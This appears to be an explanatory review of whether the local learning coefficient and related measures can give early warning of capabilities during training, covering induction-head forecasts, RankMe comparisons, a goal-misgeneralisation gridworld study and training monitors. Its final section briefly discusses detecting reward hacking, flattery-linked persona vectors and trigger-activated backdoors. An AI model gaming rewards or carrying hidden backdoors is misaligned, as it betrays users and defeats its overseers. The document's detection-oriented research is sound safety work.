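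A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act, for instance to pause the run or change the training data. It must also point to a particular capability, because a change in the LLC of a whole network could mean that the network is learning grammar, memorising addresses or simplifying a solution it already has. Even a 5% chance of a false alarm per check would produce about eight false alarms over the 154 published checkpoints of a Pythia model. The readings must also vary more with the network than with the sampler settings or the random seed, and take little enough compute to repeat throughout training.

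In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) turned most of these requirements into a scored test, but did not apply it to the LLC. The capability was the ability to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, which depends on induction heads. The proposed precursor was the previous-token head that supplies them with information. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, and set an alarm to go off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. The capability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm preceded it in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, and runs with earlier alarms acquired the capability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, which Howe calls a nowcast.

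Howe also trained networks that were blocked from acquiring the capability, either because they had only one layer or because their training text contained no repetition. None of these 15 networks set off the alarm. But in a second artificial language, where the previous token was useful for another reason, all ten blocked networks set it off. The repaired rule also required an early sign of copying in the network's behaviour, and it gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. With only 33 runs, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

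Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The capability arrived within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a new language. Halving the learning rate or batch size more than doubled the delay between alarm and arrival, so the rule, which assumed a fixed delay, failed in those cases. A proportional rule, which predicts arrival at about 1.19 times the alarm's step number, then passed another blind test on five runs. All of this evidence concerns one capability whose circuit researchers already understood.

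### Billa's comparison of five measures

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) included the LLC among its measures. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each network learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and size.

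A network counted as having acquired a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy reached 50% and stayed at or above it for three checkpoints in a row. The network acquired the task in 142 of the 144 cases. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication usually took thousands of steps, so Billa classed them as hard. The other five tasks usually took fewer than 2,500 steps.

The study's main measure is RankMe, an effective number of dimensions for a network's internal activations. For each task, Billa ran 200 examples through the network, collected the activations of the final layer in a matrix H, and computed its singular values, which measure how widely the activations spread in each independent direction. Dividing these values by their sum gives shares σ̄ᵢ that add up to 1, and

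RankMe(H) = exp( −Σᵢ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ )

RankMe is k when k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, and about 1.4 when two directions have shares of 90% and 10%. It describes activations on particular inputs, so it is not an effective parameter count.

In the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell sharply for every task. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 in networks of all sizes. It then recovered, and accuracy on the hard tasks improved only later. Billa called a measure a precursor if its characteristic change, such as the lowest point of RankMe, came before acquisition. Billa compared the five measures on the smallest network, using the eight combinations of hard task and level that it acquired.

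| Measure | What it describes | Change came before acquisition | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions of the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 second |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Sharpest curvature | 8 of 8 | 1 second |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | 6 seconds |
| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | 85 seconds |
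| LLC | Degeneracy | No discrete change found | 11 seconds |

Billa concludes that RankMe is the only reliable precursor. The Hessian and gradient covariance gave noisy readings. In modular arithmetic, for example, the largest eigenvalue swung between 200 and 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps. In this account, the LLC tracks transitions but does not predict them.

### How little a perfect precursor rate proves

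RankMe's score of 8 out of 8 is weaker evidence than it looks. RankMe collapsed within the first 1,000 steps, and the smallest network needed at least 1,600 steps for each hard combination. Any event in the first 1,000 steps, such as the end of the learning-rate warm-up, would therefore also have scored 8 out of 8.

The 100% rate for all six sizes covers only the middle level of difficulty. With all three levels, the rate is 89% for the networks with 25 million and 85 million weights. Among the hard tasks, RankMe did not predict which ones a network would acquire first.

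A bigger gap is that Billa did not measure false alarms. The comparison leaves out the hardest level of multiplication, which the smallest network never acquired. In two Pythia language models, RankMe on a logical deduction task collapsed at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Pythia-2.8B then reached 24% accuracy at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, but Pythia-410M peaked at 28% and dropped to 4%. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps for the larger model, but the signal gives little warning because it appeared in the first 1% of training in both models, including the one that failed.

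### Whether the negative result for the LLC holds

The LLC could also have scored 8 out of 8 by the standard applied to RankMe, although only because the test is so easy to pass. Billa describes the LLC curve as peaking near step 400 and then declining continuously. A peak is as definite an event as a minimum, and this one came at least 1,200 steps before the network learned any hard task.

However, a figure caption in the same paper describes the LLC as rising along with accuracy on modular arithmetic. The network learned that task between steps 3,200 and 16,000, depending on the level. According to the main text, the LLC should have been declining then, so the two descriptions cannot both be right for the same curve.

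The paper is also inconsistent about which data the LLC was estimated on. The caption of the comparison table describes all five measures as task-specific, but the discussion attributes the LLC's poor result to its combining tasks at different stages of development. The methods section describes task-specific versions of the other four measures but not of the LLC, so the LLC was probably estimated on all tasks together. If so, each combination of task and level supplied only about 4% of the examples, and a change in one of them could easily be too small to detect in the overall estimate.

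The sampler settings make the result even harder to interpret. Billa used chains of 500 steps with a localisation strength of γ = 10,000, citing Lau and colleagues, who recommend values of γ between 1 and 10. At this strength, the pull towards the trained weights is enough on its own to keep each weight within about 0.01 of its trained value. In the quadratic approximation, a direction counts for half its full value if its curvature is 10,000/(nβ). With β = 1, that curvature is 1 for n = 10,000 and 50 for n = 200. Such an estimate can be close to a rescaled Hessian trace. Five repeated estimates at each of three checkpoints agreed to within about 5%, but a strong pull makes estimates repeatable whether or not they are accurate.

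Requiring a discrete change is also a problem because the previous-token score in Howe's experiment was continuous, and the alarm was just a threshold on it. An LLC that changed smoothly could also serve as an alarm if it reliably crossed some level before a capability appeared. The study does not test this, and neither do the grokking results that Billa cites in support, because Cullen and colleagues compared the curves by eye and did not measure a time lag.

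The negative result therefore applies to one tiny network, one set of sampler settings and probably a single LLC for all tasks together. It is a reason not to expect a clear warning from that kind of estimate, but a task-specific LLC might still give one.

### What a task-specific test would involve

A better test would estimate a data-refined LLC for each task, using only that task's examples. But a network that has not yet learned multiplication is usually not near a minimum of the loss on multiplication, and the slope distorts the estimate. The ordinary estimator is therefore least reliable before the network learns the task, which is when a warning would be most useful.

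One remedy is to measure the loss against the checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did. The estimate then counts the parameters the network needs to produce its current answers, right or wrong. The experiment would show whether this count changes before the answers become right.

The test also needs runs in which the capability cannot appear. For example, one could train some networks with random answers to the multiplication problems and correct answers to everything else. Any alarm for multiplication in these runs would be false. The alarm rule should be chosen on one set of seeds and tested on another, with several values of γ. It should also give earlier warning than the loss on the task, which takes almost no compute to measure.

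Estimating eight task-specific LLCs at all 206 checkpoints would take about five hours for the smallest network, at 11 seconds per estimate. Longer chains with a weaker pull would take more time. Urdshals and colleagues needed 3.5 hours per estimate for Pythia-6.9B, so eight tasks would take 28 hours of processor time per checkpoint.

### Policy changes that performance does not show

A reinforcement learning experiment, in which networks learned from rewards, raised the hope that the LLC could reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, researchers from Timaeus and the University of Oxford replaced the loss in the definition of the LLC with the regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the network's own. They trained networks to steer a mouse to cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In one set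 of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the others.

Many networks went through three policies. They first moved the mouse up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese only if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each switch, regret fell quickly and the estimated LLC rose.

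The abstract of the January 2026 version made the stronger claim that the LLC detects such switches even where the policies perform equally well. When the cheese is in the top-left corner, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese both earn the maximum reward. The researchers therefore estimated the LLC again using only episodes with the cheese in that corner. The table gives averages for 23 networks, with the spread between networks in brackets.

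| Policy | LLC on the training mix of episodes | LLC with the cheese always in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 31 (3) | 45 (6) |
| Heads for the corner | 107 (16) | 103 (34) |
| Heads for the cheese | 562 (40) | 246 (149) |

The average LLC in the last column is 103 for corner-seeking networks and 246 for cheese-seeking ones, although the two policies have the same regret. With 23 networks, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but individual readings overlap. If the spreads are standard deviations, as the notation suggests, and the readings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen cheese-seeking network would have a lower LLC than a randomly chosen corner-seeking one about 17% of the time.

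A revised version from November 2026 drops the claim from its abstract and conclusion. It says only, in an appendix remark, that the switch is "frequently visible" as a spike or a change of slope, and that the estimates vary much more, within and between runs, than those on the training mix. The effect thus seems real on average but unreliable in a single run, which is what a monitor has to work on.

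The idea still matters for monitoring because no set of tests covers every situation. A developer who only put the cheese in the corner could not tell a corner-seeking network from a cheese-seeking one. This is a simple case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in familiar situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. A measure that changed when the policy changed could prompt the developer to test more widely. The LLC could in principle be such a measure, because solutions that compute the same function can have different LLCs.

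Such an alarm would not show what had changed, or whether the change was good. Here the LLC rose when the networks switched from the wrong goal to the right one, so it was lower during the unwanted behaviour. The LLC also fell gradually within the later phases while the policy stayed much the same. Networks that only see the cheese in the corner would be a useful control, because nothing in their training favours a switch and their LLC should show no comparable spikes.

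A period without change offers little reassurance either. The researchers prove that the free energy formula also holds with regret in place of loss, so a simpler policy can remain favored over a better one until there is enough data. They argue that an unwanted policy could therefore persist if it is simpler than the intended one, although how the formula relates to ordinary training is still an open question.

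The experiment does not show that the LLC gives advance notice, since it rose during the switches and not before them. The timing of the move from the random policy to the corner-seeking one was predictable without it. With α for the share of episodes in which the cheese is placed at random, and g for the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards, the researchers fitted

gradient steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15/(1 − g)

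For α = 0.6 and g = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The error was at most 9.1%. An LLC forecast would have to improve on that, for example by explaining why runs with the same settings switch at different times.

The revised version tests whether the LLC and the regret are linearly related, to show that the LLC is not just the regret in another form, and rejects a linear relationship (p ≈ 0.0001). But the test would give the same result if the LLC were a curved function of the regret, and the LLC would then still add no information beyond the regret.

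The estimates also required a lot of computation. Each one used five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, for a total of 144 million episodes. At eight moves per episode, that is over a billion moves, compared with about five billion for the longest training runs in the January version.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

To predict when a capability will appear, researchers must first decide what counts as its appearance. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported abilities that emerged suddenly as language models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers.

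Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p¹⁰, which rises from 3% to 35% to 90% as p goes from 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.99. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden new ability when only fully correct answers are scored.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this explains only some of the reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. In controlled experiments, many attention heads developed gradually, but their combined effect produced a sharp change in behaviour. A smooth LLC curve therefore does not rule out an abrupt new ability.

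The choice of metric changes Billa's results considerably. The log-probability of the correct answer moved halfway from its initial to its final value between 3 and 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. If this halfway point counts as acquisition, RankMe's precursor rate for hard tasks in the network with 85 million weights drops from 89% to 22%. Billa prefers accuracy because at the halfway point the networks still got no more than about 15% of the answers right.

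Accuracy is the more sensible target for a monitor, because a developer worried about a dangerous skill wants to know when the model will succeed often enough to cause harm, even if progress towards that point is smooth. But smooth progress in a behavioural score is itself a warning, and measuring it takes much less compute than estimating the LLC. An internal measure is worth computing only where such scores fail. Howe found one such case, in which the early, gradual improvement in copying had almost no relation to when the ability arrived (rank correlation −0.03), while the previous-token score predicted the arrival time well.

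The event also needs a definition that works during training, which rules out the halfway point because it depends on the final value. Howe first defined arrival as reaching half of a run's best score, but dropped this definition after a single late outlier in a Pythia model distorted the result. A fixed threshold chosen in advance avoids both problems.

### Use in real training runs

No research paper appears to document using the LLC to monitor a frontier training run or to detect unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. AI companies may have tried either without publishing the results.

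*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a full monitoring procedure. Developers would fix an acceptable range for some quantity in advance, then measure that quantity at checkpoints. If a reading fell outside the range, they would step in, for example by filtering the data or going back to an earlier checkpoint, and then test the model again. As of November 2026, no published system did all of this at scale, whatever quantity it measured.

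So far, researchers have only measured the LLC, and for large models they have done so only on saved checkpoints. Setting an acceptable range would be hard because the absolute values depend on the sampler settings. The direction of a change is also unreliable, since the LLC fell when networks began to generalise in grokking but rose when the mouse began to seek the cheese.

Other measures are better developed for fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Movement along it during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the trait, and the vector can also flag problematic training data before fine-tuning starts. Persona vectors therefore provide a link to specific traits that the LLC lacks, but only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

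A predictor based on training statistics, such as the variety of a model's outputs and the uncertainty of its reward model, has also forecast reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly while its answers get worse for users. When comparing a random case that later showed reward hacking with a random case that did not, the predictor gave the first a higher score 82% of the time.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an anomaly score for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. In one test, the researchers divided prompts into 518 groups of ten. The group related to the trigger entered the top 5% of scores within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring on many ordinary prompts. The warning came early, but the top 5% contains about 26 groups, so nearly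 all of those flagged would be false alarms.

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) describes a different early signal, the purity of features in sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks split a model's activations into separate features, ideally with one meaning each. Features that were among the purest tenth after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth and 0.22 for chance. Early purity therefore helps predict which features will be interpretable, but not what a model will be able to do.

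The LLC of a whole network on ordinary text would probably miss a backdoor, because few inputs contain the trigger and the estimates are insensitive to such weak patterns. A data-refined LLC on inputs with the trigger might be more sensitive, but only someone who already knew the trigger could compute it. The mouse experiment suggests that a hidden behaviour might also change the LLC on inputs where the output stays the same. Comparing models fine-tuned with and without a known backdoor would test this.
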